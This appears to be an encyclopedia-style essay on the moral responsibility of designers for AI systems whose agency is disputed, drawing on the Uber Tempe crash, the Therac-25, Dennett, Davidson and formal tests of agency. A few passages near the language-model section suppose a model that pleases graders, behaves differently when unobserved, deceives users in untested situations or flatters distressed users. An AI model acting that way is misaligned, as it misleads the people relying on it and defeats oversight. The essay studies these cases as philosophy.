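# Moral responsibility of designers for systems whose agency is contested

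## Agents, moral agents and designers

The moral responsibility of designers for artificial systems is a problem in the ethics of technology and the philosophy of action. It concerns who should answer for the behaviour of a computer program, robot or AI model when people disagree about whether it acts or only seems to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers deny that present computers are moral agents in the sense of bearing responsibility. That leaves the people who make the systems, but there is much less agreement about how far their responsibility extends.

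The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows where the disagreement starts. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a street, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept changing the classification. After each change, it predicted her path again without using her earlier positions.

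People describe the rest either as the system mistaking Herzberg for something else and deciding too late that it was going to hit her, or as the result of how its makers built it. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as saying that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

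The NTSB's summary uses both descriptions within two sentences, saying that the system "determined that a collision was imminent" and that the "system design precluded activation of emergency braking". The dispute is over whether "determined" is literally true of the car or is shorthand for what its engineers had arranged, not over the facts. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics*, a chapter on machines that face moral choices, raises the objection that in such cases the designers, not the device, make the moral decision.

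### Agents and patients

Agency is the capacity to act, not merely to have effects. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives the example of a pedestrian who slips on a piece of ice on the pavement and hurts her back. The ice has caused an injury but has done nothing wrong, because it has not acted. Theories differ on what else agency requires. Some count bacteria and simple learning programs as acting. The standard conception in philosophy concerns intentional action, which it ties closely to acting for reasons.

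Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly and, on most accounts, to be responsible for what one does. An agent can act wrongly without being responsible for it. Semler imagines a man who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog. The theft is wrong, but he may deserve no blame. She argues that some beings are always in roughly this position. Children, for instance, can do wrong before they can bear full responsibility for it. If she is right, a machine could in principle act wrongly without deserving blame.

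A moral patient is a being whom others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a patient. As Coeckelbergh (2015) recounts, Tom Regan thought the relevant property was being the "subject of a life", while Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, thought it was the capacity to suffer. People who ask whether robots could have moral standing mostly look for such a property too, often consciousness.

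A dog acts, and it is a moral patient because it can suffer, but most people would not call it a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders do, because on their account a search-and-rescue dog that saves a life is the source of a moral action, even though nobody holds it responsible. A newborn baby is clearly a moral patient, but it has no moral agency, and it is doubtful whether its early reflexes count as actions. A company signs contracts and sets policies, and several philosophers think it can deserve blame separately from its staff, even though it has no feelings.

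Semler reports a common assumption that every moral agent is also a moral patient, something that can be wronged, but she sees no obvious reason why that must be so. Companies are an awkward case for this assumption, and a driving system could likewise turn out to be an agent that nobody can wrong. Uber would then owe the car nothing, but its obligations to Herzberg would not change.

### Control and knowledge

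Before blaming someone for a harm, people usually ask whether she controlled what happened and whether she knew, or should have known, what her conduct might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists free choice as a further condition, but it can be treated here as part of control, since a person acting under compulsion lacks the kind of control that matters for blame.

Vasquez seems to meet both conditions. Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards her phone for long stretches, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

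Uber's engineers are a harder case because none of them was driving. But a person can also exercise control in advance. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink. Designers nearly always have this kind of control. Uber chose the one-second delay and switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

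As for knowledge, the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of a system whose limits it expected to reach in testing. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the danger of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. This second failing concerns what Uber should have known, and that standard changes with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms. The worm, a piece of code that copies itself, spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable because people knew so little about worms then, but a programmer today would get little sympathy for the same excuse.

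Some philosophers doubt that either condition will hold for long. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose control over what their machines do, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible. He argued that this creates a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

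Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or blame. A cause does not need a mind, so the software played the same causal role in the crash whether or not it is an agent.

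Backward-looking responsibility means answering for what has already happened, which includes deserving blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that after accidents with automated systems, the public tends to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Vasquez fits this description only in part, because investigators found that she could probably have prevented the collision. But they also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which it was Uber's job to guard against, so she and the company can both deserve blame.

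Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to ensure that something goes well in future. Uber had this duty towards people on the streets of Tempe before the crash, and would have had it even if the car had never hit anyone. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also began leaving Volvo's safety systems on. We can judge that these changes were worth making without first deciding who deserved blame for their absence.

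Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment for harm, and it need not involve moral blame. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber reached a settlement soon after the death, and Streetsblog (2019) reported that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges against the company or its officials. Vasquez was therefore the only one prosecuted, although the NTSB paid considerable attention to the organisation around her in its account of the causes.

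### Who the designers are

A designer is any person or company that specifies, trains, tests or releases a system. Buyers and users, such as a hospital that purchases a radiation machine and the technician who runs it, have duties of their own but are not designers. Taken literally, the definition makes Vasquez a designer, since Uber had put her in the car to help test it, but she had no say over the braking rules. We need to know what a designer controlled and knew before we can say much about what they are to blame for.

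Responsibility is harder to assign when hundreds of people train a model. Some gather the data, others write the code that rewards one output over another, others look for dangerous behaviour, and executives decide when to release it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Their standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. They thought it hard to blame any single person, and each failure alone might have killed nobody.

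Some of those people may still have been responsible, since many of them could have acted differently. Someone given a narrow task is still responsible for thinking about its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn in which a programmer had to write code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. He solved the puzzle he was given without considering that a patient might be lying underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height, and it crushed a patient. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral duty to consider that possibility, whatever the law required of him.

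For a large model, the most sensible course is to count the company as the principal designer and its staff as designers within their roles, because only the company can see all of the work and stop a release. Kirsten Martin similarly argues that a company that sells a system for a particular use takes on responsibility for the system's ethical effects in that use, because it knows the design decisions and was in a position to make them. Her argument applies less clearly to uses that nobody at the company could have foreseen. A second firm that retrains the model for its own purposes also becomes a designer, at least of what it has changed.

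### Three views of agency

Whether Uber's car acted, in the strict sense, depends on what makes something an agent. Interpretivism is the view that a system is an agent if the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes beliefs, goals and intentions to it. The best-known source of this view is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Realism about agency is the view that a system is or is not an agent because of its own properties, however anyone interprets it. A realist might look in the car's software for internal states that represented the street and guided the steering. The normative view is that whether to treat a system as an agent is a decision about our practices, which we should make for moral or practical reasons. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson comes close to this view when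 she defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions".

None of these views alone settles whether any machine is an agent. Semler, for instance, argues on both interpretivist and realist assumptions that existing AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires.

Three questions are easily confused here: whether artificial agency is a matter of interpretation, what designers owe if it is and if it is not, and whether they should care about moral agency in either case. An engineer who insists that the car only followed its programming has taken a position on agency, but not on whether Uber should have let it brake. Someone convinced that the car acted as an agent can still hold Uber to all its duties, much as people hold an owner to account for a dog that bites.

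Whether to treat artificial systems as moral agents is partly a practical question, whatever theory of action one accepts. Floridi and Sanders see an advantage in doing so because people can then modify or delete a system that behaves badly without first finding a human to blame. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, objects that this draws attention away from the humans who build and deploy the system, and leaves open who must repair it and make amends to those it has harmed.

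## A chess computer: agency as interpretation

The standard example for interpretivism is a chess-playing computer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a human opponent might predict the computer's next move and described three strategies, which he called stances.

### Three ways to predict a move

Suppose the opponent has left her queen where the computer's rook can take it. From the physical stance, she would work out the computer's reply from the state of every circuit and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. The physical stance is useful for predicting breakdowns, because only someone who examines the machine's physical condition can foresee that a component is about to burn out.

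From the design stance, she would instead use the program to predict the computer's move. Perhaps the program lists the legal moves, looks two moves ahead and scores each resulting position by the pieces left on the board. She follows these instructions herself and finds that taking the queen gets the highest score. She can ignore the circuits as long as they work as designed, but she needs a copy of the program and a lot of time. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

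From the intentional stance, she assumes that the program is good at chess. She ascribes to it the goal of checkmate and knowledge of the position, asks which move is most rational, and predicts within seconds that the rook will take the queen. This method has a higher risk of error. If the queen is bait for a checkmate five moves later, a perfectly rational player would leave it alone, but a program that looks only two moves ahead will take it. Someone who had read the program would have foreseen the blunder. The intentional stance is also little help when several moves are equally good, or when the program plays too poorly to find the best one.

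Dennett regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic. Someone playing against the computer does best with the intentional stance, an engineer redesigning the program needs the design stance, and a repairman needs the physical stance. One person can switch between them without contradicting herself. Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because we would make the same predictions if we talked about its stored information instead. He also treated moral responsibility as a separate question, and wrote that it is much harder to settle than whether we can take the intentional stance toward a machine. An interpretivist can therefore call the chess computer an agent without taking a position on blame.

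### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test for whether a pattern is really there. He used it to answer the worry that, if the intentional stance is only a strategy, anyone can find agency anywhere, for example by saying that a stone wants to stay where it is.

Dennett printed rectangles of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which produced five black bars, and he then added different amounts of random error. Sending an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer bits. With enough errors, the list becomes so long that this method no longer saves any bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

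To apply this to agents, he used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer on this grid and program it to play chess. An observer who didn't know this would see a vast number of flickering cells. She could predict their behaviour perfectly by applying the rules to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. If she realised that the system was playing chess, she could work out its likely next move in her head. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would save an enormous amount of calculation.

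Ascribing a desire to the stone has no advantage, because "it will stay there unless something moves it" is just as short and predicts just as well. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, whose followers also see patterns in events. He observes that people have made money by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

On Dennett's account, the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, but how much error to accept in return for a simpler description depends on what the interpreter needs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to realism and proposes a stricter test, under which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation from the states of the physical system. An interpretation that needed a separate entry for every state of the chess computer would fail this test.

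### Davidson's condition

Donald Davidson, who also tied the mind to interpretation, set a stricter standard for agency. He explained an action by its "primary reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a belief paired with a desire. To work out what someone believes, an interpreter has to assume that the person is largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas trace how Davidson came to treat these assumptions as separate parts of one principle of charity.

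There is also the problem of what a belief is about. Someone's belief about a rook has many causes, including the rook, the light bouncing off it and the image in her eye. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that triangulation between the believer and an interpreter settles which of these causes the belief is about.

Davidson's "Rational Animals" (1982) concludes, as Ludwig summarises it in "Triangulation Triangulated" (2011), that a creature has beliefs and desires if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. The chess computer fails this test because it exchanges moves but interprets nobody. A mouse that avoids the hole where a cat is waiting also fails, although Dennett was happy to ascribe beliefs to mice. Davidson did not rule out machines as such, and in the same paper he declined to decide whether anything besides their origin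 keeps computers from being rational.

Critics doubt that language matters this much. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, tests several readings of the argument against evidence from child development and animal psychology. She concludes that on each reading the argument either has a false premise or is invalid because "concept of belief" changes its meaning halfway through. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, defends Davidson by giving him the weaker claim that creatures without language may think, but we can never confirm that they do.

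A chatbot comes much closer to meeting Davidson's condition than a chess computer or a mouse does, because it answers questions and explains what other people meant. But part of the dispute about chatbots is whether they really speak and interpret, so the condition does not settle their case. With Dennett's broader test, we at least know what evidence to collect.

### Treating a system "as if" it were an agent

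Dennett never formally defined the intentional stance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) offer a mathematical model inspired by it. They ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more.

They describe the system only by its outward behaviour. At each step it receives one of a finite set of inputs and produces one of a finite set of actions. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far. The observer imagines an environment, ε, which receives the actions and returns the inputs. At each step the environment also gives a signal, which the system cannot detect, marking whether the system has succeeded. The imagined environment represents what the system believes about the world, and the success signal represents its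 goal. Neither has to match the world the system is actually in.

Let V(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once when the system acts in that environment. The observer may ascribe the beliefs and goal in ε to the system if

V(π, ε) ≥ V(π′, ε) for every other policy π′.

If the world were as ε describes it, nothing else the system could have done would have given it a better chance of reaching the goal.

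Every system passes this test for some ε. It does so trivially in a world where success is certain whatever happens, because every policy is then equally good. McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic system, which always responds in the same way to the same history, there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only best policy. They construct one in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) therefore question whether behaviour alone could ever distinguish agents from everything else.

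Several interpretations can fit a chess computer's behavior. We may say that it wants checkmate and believes it is playing an ordinary game. We may also say that it wants to be running when the game ends and believes that any move other than the one it makes will permanently cut its power. The second interpretation fits every move perfectly, including the blunders. The first fits less well, because a machine that wanted checkmate would sometimes have played better. McGregor and colleagues can reduce this problem by comparing the machine only with policies that have the same limits, such as a small memory.

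They admit that their model does not yet show which of the permitted interpretations is better, and suspect that stories like the one about the power cut are almost never useful. Dennett's test for patterns explains why. To use the power-cut story, an observer must already know every move the computer will make, so the story is no shorter than a transcript of its games. An observer can state the goal of checkmate in a few words and use it to predict moves in games not yet played.

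In this model, an ascribed belief also depends closely on an ascribed goal. For example, a system might have a 90 per cent chance of having already succeeded, in which case pressing button A would bring a second success. If it has not succeeded, only button B will help. It cannot tell which situation it is in. Since one success is enough, its best choice is B, and an observer can interpret it as believing that it has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an interpretation fits a fully rational system at one step, an updated version will fit at the next, provided that the update assumes success has not yet occurred. They call this value-laden filtering. When memory is limited, such an update is not always available.

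More than one good interpretation may remain after we discard the useless ones. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of interpretation. Davidson thought it harmless, like the choice between reporting a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thought the comparison misleading because rival interpretations can make different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones agree about most of what a woman named Ella believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Each has been right on some occasions when the other was wrong, and each attributes his own failures to noise. If their records are equally good in the long run, Dennett says, there is no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

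He still thinks some interpretations are better than others. An interpreter might insist that Ella did not expect the gun to fire, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. But that interpreter would have to invent another excuse for each new piece of evidence, which is usually a sign that the interpretation is wrong.

### Language models

Language models are a harder test for interpretivism than chess computers because their behaviour is far more varied and much of it resembles human conversation. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that we should ascribe beliefs and desires to these models unless we find a good reason not to. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime, we would assume that the pen-pal had a mind even though we had never met,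 and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that judgement only because we learned that a machine wrote the letters. They limit the claim to mental states that require no particular inner experience, and urge more caution about consciousness.

One reason to doubt that models understand words is that they fail at simple tasks, such as counting the letters in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models process text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though Noah built it. Such a failure is evidence against attributing an ability to a system only when the lack of that ability explains the failure better than an obstacle to using it.

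There is also evidence from inside the models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein think such findings are strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are less sure about goals, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. This doubt matters more to an interpretivist, because ascribing a lasting goal to a model will not improve our predictions if it seems to want one thing in one conversation and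 the opposite in the next.

DeVita (2026) objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism implies that too many things have minds. We can make sense of a robot vacuum's movements by saying that it wants to survey a flat for dust, but he thinks that description is false. Words like "know" and "want" suggest that a machine has the same kind of states as living things. DeVita would describe a model in neutral terms, as a system that relates a query to stored information and an output.

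To keep the predictions without that suggestion, David Chalmers has proposed the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has these if we can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. DeVita complains that this makes the explanations hollow. But hollow explanations may be enough to predict what a machine will do, as Dennett's remark about the chess computer's information store implies. DeVita's objection is stronger against a person who moves from "it wants to help me" to "it cares about me", a step that neither quasi-desires nor the intentional stance justifies.

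Chalmers has suggested that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes, derived from its internal processes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that the indeterminacy of interpretation is a problem for this project. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit all the evidence equally well, what goes into the log depends on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

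An interpretivist can reply that more evidence would break many apparent ties between interpretations. Suppose a model always admits its mistakes during testing. It may aim to be honest, or it may aim to please whoever is grading it. Both interpretations predict the same behavior in graded conversations but different behavior when the model has no sign that anyone is grading, so engineers can test it under those conditions. If both still fit equally well after extensive testing, Dennett would say that there is no further fact to find. An interpretivist who accepts this must concede that a thought log could never be a neutral record, but can remain an interpretivist because some interpretations will still predict behavior far better than others.

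Remaining ties between interpretations still matter in practice. According to the abstract, whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. If two interpretations fit everything engineers have seen, but one implies that the model will deceive people in an untested situation, nobody yet knows whether it is safe to rely on the model there.

### What follows for designers

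Interpretivism supports an argument about the people who make these systems:

1. A system is an agent with certain goals if the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes those goals to it.
2. Which interpretation is best depends on how the system behaves across a wide range of situations.
3. Designers fix much of that behaviour when they specify, train and test the system, and they choose much of how it presents itself to users.
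4. So if the system is an agent, designers have helped to make it the agent it is, and they influence how readily people see it as one.
5. People are responsible for what they bring about, to the extent that they control it and know, or should know, what it may lead to.
6. So designers are responsible, to that extent, for the system's being the agent it is. They cannot cite its agency as a fact they merely discovered and use it as an excuse.

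Premise 3's claim about behaviour is clearly true of a chess computer. Dennett describes AI research as starting from a problem stated in intentional terms, such as how to get the computer to make the right decisions, and working towards a design that solves it. The engineers had the goal of checkmate in mind before they had a machine to ascribe it to.

On Dennett's account, giving a chess computer a face changes its apparent agency, or how users see it, but does not make it more of an agent. Agency and apparent agency are harder to separate in chatbots, because saying "I want" is part of the behaviour we interpret. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that people increasingly ascribe minds to chatbots largely because of deliberate design decisions. He points out that the model underneath ChatGPT was no great advance on earlier ones, but OpenAI had tuned it for conversation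 and made it available to everyone.

Premise 3 is weaker where a system learns. A company that trains a language model chooses the text and decides which answers to reward, but it does not write the resulting behaviour line by line and may be surprised by it. The researchers who trained the Othello model discovered that it tracked the board, but they had still made the model, and after that discovery they could no longer claim ignorance. Similarly, a designer who finds an unwanted goal in a model may not be to blame for failing to foresee it, but she can then decide whether to retrain the model or release it as it is.

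The conclusion is also limited, because designers could be responsible for a system's goals without being to blame for every act that follows from them. Similarly, parents help to make their children the agents they are, but we do not blame them for everything their children do as adults. The argument does rule out the excuse that the system simply turned out to be an agent, as if its makers had played no part in that.

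A realist about agency could accept most of this, since designers also build whatever inner states a realist thinks matter. Interpretivism makes a difference when a company trains a chatbot to behave consistently as though it wanted something. A realist may say that the company has only produced misleading evidence of a desire. An interpretivist thinks that behaving this way consistently enough across situations is all there is to having the desire, so a company that achieves this has produced the desire itself.

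A critic may object that interpretivism lets a company pick whichever interpretation suits it. The company could advertise a chatbot as a companion that cares about its users and then, after the chatbot encourages someone to self-harm, tell a court that the chatbot only predicts words. Dennett himself says we may switch stances at will.

But switching stances does not change what the company built or what it could have foreseen. The knowledge condition covers predictions from every stance available to the designer. Suppose that, by treating the chatbot as if it wanted to prolong conversations, engineers could have predicted that it would agree with almost anything a distressed user said. The company is then responsible for foreseeing this even if nobody could have worked it out from the code. If the code or the training data showed the danger, the company is not excused because the chatbot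 seemed kind.

The company's interpretation also has to fit the evidence. If the company claims that the chatbot was only trying to help, investigators can check whether that holds in other conversations. If they find that the chatbot flattered users whether or not flattery helped them, the company will need one special excuse after another, like the interpreter who says that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates.

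The objection does succeed where two interpretations are equally good. Perhaps the chatbot's whole record fits the aim of comforting people and the aim of keeping them talking equally well. On Dennett's view there would then be no fact about which aim it had. The company would naturally prefer to speak of comfort, and interpretivism alone could not rule that out. The best remedy is to make the company commit itself in advance, as Brown and Jones do when they bet on Ella. Before release, it would state which goals it ascribes to the system and what behaviour would prove it wrong, and it would test the system in situations where rival interpretations predict different behaviour. If the interpretations remain tied, the company should take precautions against the more dangerous one. It has a forward-looking duty to prevent harms that it has good reason to expect, and an interpretation that has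 predicted the system's behaviour as well as any other is a good reason.

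## A thermostat: agency as a fact about the system

A simple thermostat switches the heater on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. An interpretivist can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, and then ask whether this description helps anyone predict what it will do. For a realist about agency, the description's usefulness doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an agent, because everyone could find the description useful and still be wrong. Realists therefore have to say which properties make something an agent and how anyone could detect them.

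### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test on which an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm passes because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

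Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Because the floor is icy, the mouse goes where it means to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Suppose an experimenter now swaps the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find this out. Heading left now has the 70 per cent chance, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch. The repeated trials are essential, because a mouse that could not learn of the change could not respond to it, whatever it wanted.

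The same method separates ends from means. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way, the mouse would do better to head away from the cheese. But if where it ended up no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, because the ice mattered only for getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, experiments like these correctly identify which parts of a system make decisions and what they aim at. One assumption is that agents always choose their best option, which real agents often fail to do.

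Kenton and colleagues test whether a thermostat is an agent by imagining that its heater has been altered to cool the room. When the room gets cold, an ordinary thermostat will still switch the heater on, and it will leave it on as the room gets colder. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its engineers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat machine learning the same way. Training a program to warm the room would produce a different program if the heater worked in reverse, but most programs stop adapting once training ends.

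Strictly, then, their agent is the combined system of engineer and thermostat, but the engineer does all the adapting. Without her, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room, whereas she could notice the problem without a thermostat and find another way to heat the room. For a machine this simple, the test points to the engineer as the agent.

Cleverer thermostats are harder to classify. An engineer could program a thermostat to swap its "on" and "off" commands whenever the room gets colder after the heater comes on. It would adapt to a reversed heater, but not to one that needed two signals instead of one, unless the engineer had planned for that too. This thermostat seems more of an agent than the ordinary thermostat and less of one than the engineer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues for giving a yes-or-no verdict rather than a degree, and proposes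 a continuous measure.

The method also has trouble distinguishing agents that want the same thing. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a robot helps a person get what they want, and the algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. This seriously limits the method's use for questions of responsibility, because engineers usually try to make a machine share their goals. The method can show that a group of people and machines pursues a goal without showing how much of the pursuit is attributable to each.

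### How much depends on the observer

Kenton and colleagues concede that their result depends on which variables the observer includes in her model. If she leaves out the room's temperature, for instance, the heater's output may look like the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes this point further with the mouse example. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent if the model has separate variables for things like the mouse's rule for choosing, but not if it lacks them, although both models describe essentially the same situation.

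*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true of every test. It starts from a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To decide whether a system has any of these properties, the paper argues, an observer must first make a choice that the system does not determine. The paper calls these choices together a reference frame.

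She must first choose a boundary. The thermostat could be the box on the wall, or the box and the heater together. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.

A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. To say whether a thermostat is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose which causes to consider. The thermostat starts the heating if her account begins with the temperature reading, but the tenant starts it if her account begins with the tenant turning the dial.

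Goals are harder still because, whatever a system does, some goal fits it, as in McGregor and colleagues' model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. An observer can rule out such goals with a principle, such as Dennett's preference for interpretations that help predict behaviour, but Abel and colleagues count the principle as one more choice.

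Whether a thermostat adapts depends on what counts as adapting. Its output changes with the temperature, but it always gives the same output for the same reading. The thermostat that swaps its commands raises the same problem about its rule. One observer will say it learned that the heater was reversed, and another that it has followed one long rule since it left the factory.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they admit that they have neither formally defined a reference frame nor proved their claim. Their examples show that an observer has to choose, but not that every choice is equally good. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and someone standing on the track has good reason to use the second figure because the train could hit them. Similarly, someone investigating a house fire has reason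 to draw the boundary around whatever the company sold and to include the causes that the company could have changed. After the investigator makes those choices, an experiment can settle whether the thermostat adapts.

Their argument also applies to people. We can draw the boundary around an engineer in several ways, and trace her decisions back to her employer's instructions or her training. If frame-dependence made it doubtful that the company's products really act, it would make it equally doubtful that its staff do, and nobody would accept that as a defence.

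### A hierarchy of information processing

In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of the perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature. But Abel and colleagues already accept that conclusion. A better reply would be a test that does not depend on the observer, and Kagan and colleagues try to supply one by sorting systems according to how they process information.

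Let I be the information a system receives and R its response. Leaving out random noise, a Class I system follows the rule

R = αI,

where α is a scaling factor that does not depend on the input. It has no memory. A Class II system follows

R = T[I],

where the transformation T can use a stored trace of earlier inputs but never changes. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

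Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ], and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

where G is the rule for updating it. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough to make something one.

They simulated one device from each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each a repeating signal and plotted output against input. The thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor retraced the same loop, which shows memory, while the self-adjusting one's loop gradually drifted.

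The results for the two memristors are clearer than those for the thermostat. In the simulation, the thermostat's switch flips on a fixed schedule whatever signal comes in, which is an odd way to model a device meant to respond to temperature. Kagan and colleagues also put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" as another name for on/off control. Perhaps they mean that some thermostats remember whether they are already heating, which keeps them from switching on and off rapidly around the set temperature. Whether that memory belongs to the thermostat depends on where we draw its boundary.

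The division between Class II and Class III has a similar weakness. We could describe a changing transformation and its unchanging update rule, G, as one fixed rule with a larger memory. Kagan and colleagues describe the ordinary memristor this way. Its resistance changes with use, but they treat the resistance as an internal state governed by a fixed law. The drift they measured is real, but an observer can still choose whether to call it a new rule or more memory, so Kagan and colleagues have not refuted Abel and colleagues.

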